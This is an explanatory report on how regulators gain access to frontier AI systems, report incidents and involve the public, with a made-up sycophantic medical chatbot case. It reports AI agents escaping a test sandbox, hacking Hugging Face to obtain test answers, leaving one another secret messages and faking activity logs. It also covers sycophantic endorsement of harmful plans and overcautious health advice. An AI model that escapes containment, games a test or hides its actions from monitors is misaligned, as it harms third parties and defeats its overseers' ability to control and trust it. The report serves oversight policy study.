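# Regulator access to frontier AI systems and public representation in their oversight

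## What correcting an AI system involves

Regulator access to AI systems is the ability of public authorities to examine an AI model and the company's records about it, and to question the people who built it. Public representation in oversight means giving the people a system affects a part in decisions about it. Both matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The few companies that train these models, called developers, hold the models, the records of their development and testing, and most of the expertise needed to interpret either. The effects fall largely on other people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that ChatGPT, the company's chatbot, had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, and a chatbot's advice also reaches relatives, doctors and others who never use it.

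Correction means finding a fault in an AI system, having the developer fix, restrict or withdraw the system, and confirming the result. Developers routinely correct their own systems. Outside authorities intervene when the developer has not noticed the fault, disputes it or prefers to wait.

### The parts of a deployed system

A chatbot consists of a model and the software around it, and the developer can change any part of it. The model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer places instructions, called the system prompt, ahead of every conversation, adds safeguards such as filters that block dangerous requests or replies, and gives the model tools such as web search or the ability to run code. The developer also controls who may use the system, how often and for what.

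*Deployment Corrections* (2023), an early proposal for handling incidents with frontier models, lists remedies at most of these points. A developer can block particular users or admit only approved ones, cap the number of requests, filter outputs, cut off tools or forbid high-stakes uses. It can also take the model off the market and, at the extreme, destroy it. Nearly all of these remedies depend on the developer running the model on computers it controls, so most are unavailable once people have downloaded the weights.

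OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how training sets the weights of the models behind ChatGPT. Staff start with a base model, which has already had a first, general round of training, and train it further on examples of ideal answers. They then have it answer many prompts, score its answers, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores combine several "reward signals", such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the balance among these signals shapes how the model behaves.

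A version of a model is a finished set of weights. An update is any change to a system in use, and many updates do not change the product's name. OpenAI made five major updates to its model GPT-4o in about a year, each combining smaller changes that staff had often tested separately. Knowing that "GPT-4o" gave someone bad advice is therefore not enough to identify the system that gave it.

Developers can also update an AI system without changing its weights. In March and April 2026, three changes of this kind degraded Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces one problem to a lower default for how long the model reasons, another to a bug that kept erasing the model's earlier reasoning, and the third to a new instruction to keep messages short. That instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing. When staff later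 ran a broader set of tests, one showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days after shipping it.

Developers also use models inside their own companies, whether or not they release them publicly. Definitions of this internal deployment vary. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reserves the term for systems available only within the company. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research or producing training data, even if the public can use the same model. The wider definition suits correction better, because a company could withdraw a faulty model from its customers and still use it to build the next one. Outsiders would probably not notice, since, as Kwon and Casper point out, a purely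 internal model generates none of the user reports, press coverage and researchers' analyses that a public product does. Internal copies also often run with fewer safeguards.

### One fault, followed through five steps

Correcting an AI system has five steps: noticing the problem, finding the facts, deciding, ordering a remedy and checking the result. An invented case illustrates what a regulator must see at each step. A developer updates its chatbot, and the new version begins to endorse dangerous medical plans. When a user writes that she intends to stop taking her epilepsy medicine, the chatbot praises her for taking charge of her health and gives her a schedule for stopping.

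Real events have come close to this. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o markedly sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and validated whatever they proposed. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that when one user feigned an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, ChatGPT replied with lines celebrating hunger. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death. Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026) reports their allegation that GPT-4o drew up a timetable for reducing her medicine and discouraged her from discussing it with her doctors. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it involved an older version of ChatGPT.

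In the invented case, the first person to notice a problem might be a neurologist who sees two odd relapses in a week. Each one alone looks like bad luck. To connect them with the chatbot, the regulator needs a dated list of updates to compare them with, the developer's complaint figures, and any doubts its testers raised before release. In 2025, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the behavior of a new version of its chatbot felt slightly off. The formal tests looked good, though none of the release tests tracked sycophancy, and users in a small trial liked the new version, so the company released it. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance and, by its own account, put too little detail in the release notes.

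Next come the facts: whether the fault is real, how often it occurs and which part of the system causes it. Investigators could put the same few hundred medical plans to the old version and the new one and compare the replies. For that they need both versions, set up as the public receives them. They also need the instructions, an account of what changed in training, and the developer's test results. (How far into the model itself they must look depends on the fault.)

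Without a company's records, outsiders have to guess why its model misbehaved. In 2025 a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had extracted GPT-4o's hidden instructions. Fortune (2025) reported that he compared them with the instructions in use after OpenAI reversed an update that had made the model flatter users, and picked out wording that could have caused the flattery. A day later OpenAI published an early assessment that pointed mainly to training, which outsiders could not have examined by reading the instructions. According to the assessment, several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, had together weakened the main signal that held sycophancy in check.

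Then someone has to decide whether the fault is serious enough to act on, and how. The options here range from a warning, to a filter on questions about medication, to restoring the previous version. The regulator needs to know what harm each option would do, including to people the fault never affected. A filter would also block a patient who wants to know whether a missed dose is dangerous. Restoring the previous version would undo any other improvements in the update.

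A usable order specifies the version, the products, the deadline and any internal deployment it covers. To write one, the regulator must know which earlier versions still work and which customers have built services on the current version. The technical part can be quick. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions late on a Sunday to reduce the problem. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

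Checking the result requires access to the system the public is using, and tests other than the ones that missed the fault. Anthropic's own checks failed in 2026, and InfoQ (2026) lists among the reasons that staff were using different builds from customers and that the test suite was too narrow. Meanwhile, an outside user, Stella Laurenzo, analyzed 6,852 session files and documented a decline in the depth of the model's reasoning. Anthropic's account does not confirm all of her claims, but it broadly matches the symptoms she described. A regulator checking the medical fix would also want evidence like hers, drawn from a sample of real conversations before and after the fix.

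### Who can compel what

Several kinds of body do parts of this work. They differ most in what they can force a developer to do.

| Body | What it can compel | Where its power stops |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Documents and answers; under some laws also fines, restrictions or withdrawal | The limits of its statute |
| State attorney general | Changes and penalties, through a lawsuit | A judge must agree |
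| Government testing institute | Usually nothing; it enters by agreement | It can report and advise |
| Private evaluator | What its contract grants | The developer can decline to renew |
| Company board | Anything inside the company, including withdrawal of a model | Its duties run to the company |

The European Commission is a regulator in this sense. In October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information, which are formal demands for documents or answers. It did so after AI agents from both companies had broken out of test environments and hacked other organizations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the Commission was planning formal proceedings. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

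American state attorneys general have to go through the courts. In December 2025, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*, 42 of them wrote to AI companies demanding better safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional" outputs. That letter was not binding, but in October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI, and Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026) notes that they want orders forcing changes to how ChatGPT works. Their complaints include dangerous medical advice, according to AP's *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026), so the invented fault could well come before a judge this way. Injured users can ask for similar orders. Reuters' *ChatGPT's advice kept man from seeking medical treatment for dangerous condition* (2026) describes a Florida pastor's suit seeking to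 pause the rollout of OpenAI's health product until third parties have audited its safety.

Government testing institutes have the technical skill to evaluate AI systems but very little power to compel developers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and developers frequently gave it models with safeguards reduced or removed. Yet CAISI described its agreements with developers as driving "voluntary product improvements", and Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* noted that it lacked permanent legal standing. In August the White House completed a testing framework for advanced models, which is also voluntary. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that officials had not disclosed the text.

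Britain's AI Security Institute has the same weakness. In September 2026 it wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organization outside the United States had access to the model Mythos 5.1. Press reports that month said the White House was asking OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that by October the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, had already called for a regulator that can compel access, set conditions for release and intervene over harms, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

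Companies sometimes invite private evaluators to examine their systems and give them deeper access than governments get. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein of METR, an AI evaluation organization, who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In the medical case, an evaluator of this kind or a testing institute might well be the first to identify the fault, but ending it would still require a decision by the company, a regulator or a court.

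### Why test results do not settle the decision

Even when a regulator has all the facts, it has to decide how much risk is acceptable and for whom. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, on 60 written cases from 21 medical specialties. Three doctors had set the correct level of urgency for each case. The researchers varied the circumstances of each case in 16 ways, producing 960 exchanges. According to *Μελέτη-βόμβα* (2026), a report in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea, the product underrated the urgency of 52% of the true emergencies, in some cases advising an assessment within 24 to 48 hours when the patient needed to go to a hospital immediately. When a friend or relative in the scenario played down the symptoms, its advice shifted strongly toward less urgent care.

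ChatGPT Health was also overcautious, though press accounts differ on how often. Ta Nea reports that it misjudged 35% of non-urgent cases. dpa-AFX's *Independent Review Raises Safety Concerns Over ChatGPT Health Feature* reports that it told nearly 65% of people who were in no danger to seek urgent care.

A developer can often reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. A chatbot that sends more people to the hospital will catch more emergencies, but other people will lose a day's wages or face a large bill for nothing. The study doesn't establish how many needless visits one caught emergency is worth, and a diabetic and an uninsured parent might reasonably disagree. OpenAI replied that the research may not represent real-world use. That may be true, but a regulator must still judge how much proof to demand while, by Reuters' figure, 40 million users a day ask ChatGPT about health.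 *Deployment Corrections* warned that shutting down a model could also cause deaths if some industries depend on it, and observed in 2023 that work on setting risk tolerances for frontier models was only beginning.

The people a system affects, whether or not they use it, have a claim to be heard on such judgments because they will live with the outcome. They also know things that tests don't capture, such as why someone would ask a chatbot about epilepsy medicine before asking a doctor. *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* adds that a handful of firms hold the expertise that oversight needs, so they end up writing the terms of their own regulation. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) favors democratic processes commissioned by companies, governments and international bodies to supplement what individual governments do.

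The opposing view is that the public already has representatives. Voters choose governments, which appoint regulators, and both can lose their jobs over what they do, whereas a panel of patients is accountable to nobody. Himmelreich's *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022) argues that the call for broader and deeper participation rests on weak grounds and duplicates existing institutions. He also considers it expensive, morally short-sighted and the wrong kind of response to the underlying problems. In an October 2026 speech quoted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that if the state cannot control the technologies on which the country depends, "neither can the people that it represents".

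This kind of representation is useful only to the extent that the state has power and acts openly. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute responded that Narayan's announcement gave regulators no new powers and placed no obligations on developers. In the United States, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November 2026 that the federal testing center, by then renamed, had stopped publishing its research and had been asked to report informally to a White House office. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, which discusses a US directive issued three days after Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model, describes decisions about who may use such models as moving out of open politics. Elections also do not represent people abroad. A British patient, for example, cannot vote for or against the American officials who may influence which models British testers see.

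Himmelreich's case looks strongest where a competent regulator with real powers faces an urgent fault. Stopping a chatbot from praising people who quit their epilepsy medicine doesn't require a citizens' panel, and waiting for one would do harm. The case is weaker on ongoing questions, such as how cautious medical advice should be in general, where OpenAI concedes that a single default cannot fit every preference. It is weaker still on decisions that a company makes alone. Before the April 2025 release, OpenAI did in a sense ask the public, by giving the update to a small group of users, who liked it, judging by what they clicked.

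## Learning that a system needs correction

A regulator has few ways to discover faults in a frontier model on its own, so it usually relies on reports from the developer, employees, outside experts or people the system has harmed. By law, developers must report some incidents, and some employees and experts have a protected right to raise concerns. Members of the public can write in, but often no one is required to reply.

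### What developers must report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). New York's RAISE Act copies much of SB 53. New York's governor signed the final version in March 2026, but the law firm Davis Polk notes that the act does not take effect until January 1, 2027, so no developer has yet had to report under it.

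In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for these reports. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's underlying duties apply from August 2, 2025, and the Commission can enforce them from August 2, 2026. A company that doesn't sign the Code must still report incidents, but it can show compliance in another way.

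The two state laws, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, define a reportable incident in the same words. The Code's safety chapter, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires reporting in a much wider range of cases.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | EU Code of Practice |
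|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Voluntary; the AI Act duty behind it is in force and enforceable |
| Who reports, and to whom | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Frontier developers, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Signatories, to the EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
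| Trigger | A "critical safety incident" | The same definition | A model's direct or indirect part in a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental-rights law, a serious cybersecurity breach, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination, or from facts that support a reasonable belief | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
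| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same | No separate deadline |
| Content | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, whether it involved internal use | The same | Dates, victims, chain of events, model and response; later a root-cause analysis |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats, large developers only | 3% of yearly sales, under the AI Act |

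Both state laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a "large" developer is one with yearly revenue above $500 million. A smaller company that trains such a model must also report incidents, but the penalty clauses do not apply to it.

When each deadline starts may matter as much as its length. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, so a company that is still investigating can argue that it has not discovered one yet. New York's deadline can also start when the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred. Under the Code, a reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough to start the deadline.

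If the woman in the invented case followed the chatbot's schedule for stopping her epilepsy medicine and died, neither state law would require a report. Both laws mainly address catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model that evades control. Bad medical advice doesn't fall into any of these categories, no matter how many people follow it.

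A company that signed the Code would have ten days to report a death after learning that its model had played a part in it. Signatories also promise to search police and media reports, social media and incident databases for such cases, and to tell users how to report them to the company or the authorities. These measures might not reach a neurologist who has seen two odd relapses and does not know that her patients use a chatbot.

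Article 73 of the AI Act sets a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as AI used to screen job applicants. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on that duty does not cover incidents with general-purpose models.

### The Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It had turned off the filters that block such work for customers and confined its AI agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access. Arnold and Llerena (2026) recount in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the agents exploited a previously unknown flaw to get online. They then broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. KQED reports that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face disclosed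 the breach on July 16, and OpenAI identified its own models as the cause five days later.

On August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The wording of SB 53 largely explains his answer.

Under the statute, loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Most people would probably say that OpenAI lost control of agents that escaped a sandbox and attacked another company, but nobody was hurt. Theft of a model's weights also counts only if it causes injury, and the agents were seeking test answers, not weights. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, and the statute lists unsupervised cyberattacks among those risks, but the damage was far below the scale the statute requires.

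A developer must also report a model that deceives it to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) write in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the law covers only behavior outside an evaluation, which would exclude the breach. The exclusion in the law's text is narrower. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking on a set task in a closed environment, and Arnold and Llerena think the exclusion arguably doesn't extend to an attack on a real company. They see the requirement of increased catastrophic risk as the main obstacle to applying the law to the breach, because it caused limited financial damage and no injuries. In July they also could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide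 what they were doing.

In late August an outside investigation, which OpenAI had permitted, found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks much like deceiving a developer to defeat its monitoring, so the case that reporting was mandatory is stronger than when Snow testified. That case must still meet the requirement of increased catastrophic risk. California's attorney general, the only official who can sue for penalties under SB 53, has opened an investigation, and a court could still disagree with Snow.

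The definition has a practical defect because a developer must judge whether an event shows increased catastrophic risk before it knows whether it must report the event, and outsiders need the report to make the same judgment. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has asked California to strengthen the law.

In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Herbosch (2026) writes that European law covered the breach but warns that it may not cover future incidents. In Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026), Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had hacked three other companies, both informed the Commission before the incidents became public. The Commission could not have fined anyone for staying silent at the time, because its enforcement powers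 began only on August 2.

Reporting has still been uneven. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

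OpenAI filed a report with the European Commission about DseWiki, a German site for software developers. Four outside researchers found that thousands of agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems used the site as a noticeboard between May 11 and July 2, making 14,666 edits. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) says that the Commission would not reveal when the report arrived, so the public cannot tell whether it came before or after the researchers' findings.

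### Models that stay inside the company

One of the models that attacked Hugging Face had not been released. Arnold and Llerena call the breach the first known autonomous cyber incident carried out by systems not yet available to the public. Months earlier, Kwon and Casper had compared the rules as of January 2026 and found that internal deployment can escape oversight because the scope of the rules is unclear, because periodic checks cannot keep up with systems that change continuously, and because regulators cannot independently find out what companies are running.

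SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to send the state a summary every three months of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. California lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule, while in New York the state's office must agree to it. The state receives no underlying test data, and Kwon and Casper found no mechanism for independent verification. The laws also don't define which changes to an internal model require a new disclosure between summaries.

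The word "any" also means that a company that makes no assessment has nothing to summarize. Both laws do require large developers to publish and follow a framework describing how they assess internal risks, but the companies write these frameworks themselves. Arnold and Llerena warn that a reporting duty tied to risk assessments rewards companies for assessing less unless the assessments must meet minimum standards.

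The AI Act has a broader formal scope. Kwon and Casper read it as covering systems that a company puts into service for its own use and exempting only those developed and used solely for scientific research and development. However, a company does not have to submit detailed reports on a model until it places the model on the market. Before then, the AI Office mainly gets a general description of the company's safety process. Companies must report incidents throughout a model's life, so the regulator could first notice a particular internal model because of an accident.

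The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would let officials request code, data and weights. Kwon and Casper point out that its penalties apply only once a company releases a system, and that officials would need to know which company to ask. New York's law helps officials find the right company by requiring large developers to register and name a contact. The registration identifies the company and its owners but not the models it runs.

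A state might also keep what it learns to itself. California's law lets officials pass incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but the provision doesn't mention the summaries on internal use. New York's office may share incident reports and summaries with other government bodies. The public will see only anonymized totals, starting in January 2027 in California and a year later in New York.

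### Employees who speak up

If a developer doesn't report an internal problem, its employees may be the only others who know about it. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the American advocacy group ARI, argues that enforcing the California law will depend on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

SB 53 gives strong protection to some employees who report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. They must reasonably believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The company may not punish them or use a contract to silence them. If an employee shows in court that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed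 the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who has used it.

These rights belong to "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. An engineer on a health product who notices the dangerous epilepsy advice probably falls outside the definition, and the danger is not catastrophic as the statute defines it. California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves intact, protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law. An employee who reports something dangerous but legal could be protected by neither law.

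The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions. New York's general labor law doesn't mention AI, but it partly makes up for this by protecting workers who tell a supervisor or public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Our engineer might therefore be safer in New York.

Since August 2, 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has extended the Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. National authorities that receive a report must normally acknowledge it within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. Like California's general whistleblower law, the directive protects reports of breaches, so an employee worried about a danger that no rule forbids has less protection.

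### Alerts from experts

The AI Act also sets up a scientific panel of independent experts. Under Article 90, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk and should therefore face the stricter duties. The alert must give the facts and the panel's reasons.

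There is no deadline for sending an alert, and the Commission doesn't have to act on one, though it may use its powers to request information or evaluate the model. The panel cannot compel a developer to hand over anything and can only ask the Commission to request information for it. An alert is therefore more likely to expose a pattern that outsiders can see, such as a series of studies finding the same dangerous medical advice in several countries, than a fault in a model that only the developer's staff have used.

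### Complaints from the public

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both give anyone a way to report a critical safety incident. The report must explain why the event qualifies under the statutory definition, which the neurologist could not do. The state "shall" review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. The RAISE Act expressly gives injured people no right to sue over violations, and only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53.

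Article 85 of the AI Act lets any person or organization complain about a suspected breach of the Act to a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the article does not entitle the person to a decision or set a deadline for a reply. Under European data protection law, by contrast, someone who complains to a data protection authority and hears nothing for three months can take the authority to court.

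People affected by general-purpose models are in a weaker position still, because the Commission, rather than national authorities, supervises these models. Article 89 gives a right to complain about the models' providers only to "downstream providers", companies that build their own AI systems on someone else's model. If a clinic used such a system, the company that supplied it could file a complaint but a patient could not.

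She might have a way around this if the same company made both the chatbot and the model inside it. In that case, Article 75 gives the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over the chatbot, and she could try sending the Office an Article 85 complaint. Even if the Office accepted the complaint, she would have no guarantee of an answer.

Other public bodies can sometimes take up a complaint. Article 77 lets authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, obtain the documents that the Act requires for listed high-risk systems. If the documents don't show whether someone's rights were violated, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organize a technical test. This could help a job applicant rejected by a hiring system, but it does little for someone who asked a general chatbot about her medicine, because that use is not normally on the high-risk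 list.

A person harmed by a general-purpose model can therefore sue its developer if ordinary negligence or product liability law gives her a claim, and the company then has to respond. She cannot force a regulator to open a case under the AI Act or either state law.

Some British consumer groups can force a regulator to respond to their concerns. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, groups designated by the government, such as Which? and Citizens Advice, can file a "super-complaint" with the Competition and Markets Authority. The group must argue that a feature of a market appears to be significantly harming consumers. Within 90 days, the authority must publish a response stating what action it will take, if any, and why.

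A super-complaint about chatbots that give medical advice could combine hundreds of cases that would each look like bad luck on their own. But the procedure is too slow for an urgent fault, and it addresses how a market works rather than whether one version of a model is defective. The authority may also decide to do nothing, provided that it explains why.

### Whether more reports would help

Wider reporting duties and stronger complaint rights would bring in more reports and complaints, many of them trivial. A spokesperson for California's emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". A small office that receives thousands of minor reports could miss a serious one. Companies might also look less carefully for problems if every discovery created legal work and bad publicity.

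The evidence so far suggests that developers would not file more reports than a regulator could read. California's reporting threshold was high enough to exclude, in the state's view, one of the year's most widely discussed AI incidents. The number of companies is also small. ABC Color reports that by September 2026 the Commission had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers. If thirty companies each filed one report a week, the total would be about 1,600 a year, which a modest specialist staff could read.

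The burden of reporting depends on both what triggers a report and what it must contain. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents to include events that could have caused harm but didn't. A few lines on each near miss would be reasonable, but a long investigation of every one would be wasteful. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief initial notice, more details later if officials want them, and periodic reports for less urgent events. They would also let regulators adjust the list of reportable incidents as some kinds become well understood. The EU Code already allows a company to combine similar incidents in one report. California requires very little information about very few events, so its short form could easily cover many more.

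The objection is more serious for complaints from the public. If a chatbot had a billion weekly users and one in a million complained each week, a regulator would receive 1,000 complaints a week about that product alone. It could not investigate them all, which is a reasonable defense of the word "may" in the American laws. But it could record the date, product and kind of harm for each complaint, and compare the totals with the developer's list of updates. Two relapses reported by one neurologist would prove little, but forty reports from different clinics, all dated after the same update, would justify demanding the developer's records.

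## Obtaining the legal power to demand access

A regulator can ask a developer for its records, but the developer has to hand them over only if a law requires it. The European Union has given its regulator unusually wide powers over frontier models, and the regulator began using them in August 2026. American and British government testers mostly get access because developers agree to it, though two bills in Congress would change that in the United States.

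### The European procedure

The European Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its preferred tool and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough.

The mildest formal power is to request information. According to *Article 91* in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, the Commission may demand the documents that the Act already requires a provider to keep, plus anything else it needs to assess the provider's compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawyers may reply on the provider's behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what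 they send.

Because the information must be necessary to assess compliance, the Commission has to connect its questions to a legal duty. For the invented epilepsy chatbot, the most likely duty is to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable harm to public health that can spread at scale, and a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could plausibly cause that. But the risk must also be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, so a developer could reply that much weaker chatbots give bad medical advice too.

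The European Commission's *Article 92* also lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself on two grounds, but the office must first consult the AI Board, a body of member states' representatives. It may evaluate a model to check compliance if the answers to its requests were insufficient. It may also do so to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, without having to send written questions first.

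A provider that intentionally or negligently refuses access, ignores a request or gives misleading answers risks a fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph (2026) calculates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would be more than €9 billion. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

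These articles give officials no express right to enter a developer's premises and examine a model there, so a company willing to pay the fine could keep them out for some time. But when a company builds a finished product on its own model, the AI Office can inspect premises and interview people under Article 75a, according to Mondaq. The AI Office could therefore inspect the epilepsy chatbot if the same company made both the chatbot and the model behind it.

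Under Article 111, providers also have until August 2, 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. This extension probably covers GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, unless its later updates count as a new model.

### What the Commission can reach

Article 92 mentions access through APIs, which are software connections for sending inputs to a model and receiving its outputs, and through "further appropriate technical means", including source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August 10, spells out what those means may be. Article 2 of the regulation lists:

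- access through APIs;
- internal access;
- source code;
- the model's weights;
- the infrastructure on which the provider hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while interacting with the model.

Access may also include every level available to the provider's own employees, and can go further. If a developer's engineers can run a model without its filters or look up what it did in an earlier session, the Commission can ask to do the same.

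The regulation covers some of the ways a provider could formally comply and still obstruct an evaluation. The Commission can set minimum standards for the speed and capacity of the connection, since a test that needs thousands of runs might otherwise never finish. The provider may not impose technical or other constraints that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also require the provider to turn off logging of the evaluators' activity, because a provider that could read the test questions might learn which behavior the regulator suspects and could then train the model to pass.

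The access must still be appropriate to the aim of the evaluation, so a developer could argue that officials don't need the weights to test a chatbot's medical advice. The decision demanding access must also specify the components and the deadline. The list doesn't mention earlier versions of a model, so an evaluator who wants to compare the chatbot before and after an update should make sure the decision specifies both versions.

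The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. Under Article 3, it must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any AI provider, has had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months, or has been appointed by the Commission before. None of these automatically disqualifies an expert, which is probably sensible, since many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned by working with developers. Experts must declare their interests and protect the information they see. The provider can object to an expert if it gives reasons, but the Commission makes the final decision on the appointment.

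Article 4 gives the Commission several ways to choose experts. It can publish a call for candidates and keep a standing list, then pick from that list later without another selection round. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or hire experts through the EU's ordinary procurement rules. Only the standing list and the panel seem fast enough for an urgent fault.

### The first requests

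The Commission sent its first formal requests in late August 2026. Mondaq dates them to August 29, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported them on August 26. One set covered safety and security, and the other covered copyright and training data. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the first went to about ten companies and the second to about 20, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

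The safety questions were mostly about how the companies work. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that they covered protection against model theft by people or other AI systems, and monitoring after release. The Commission also asked what access companies give outside evaluators and how they respond to the evaluators' recommendations. It left out some developers because it had already been in close dialogue with them. The answers can show that a company has no good way of catching faults, but they are unlikely to reveal a particular fault.

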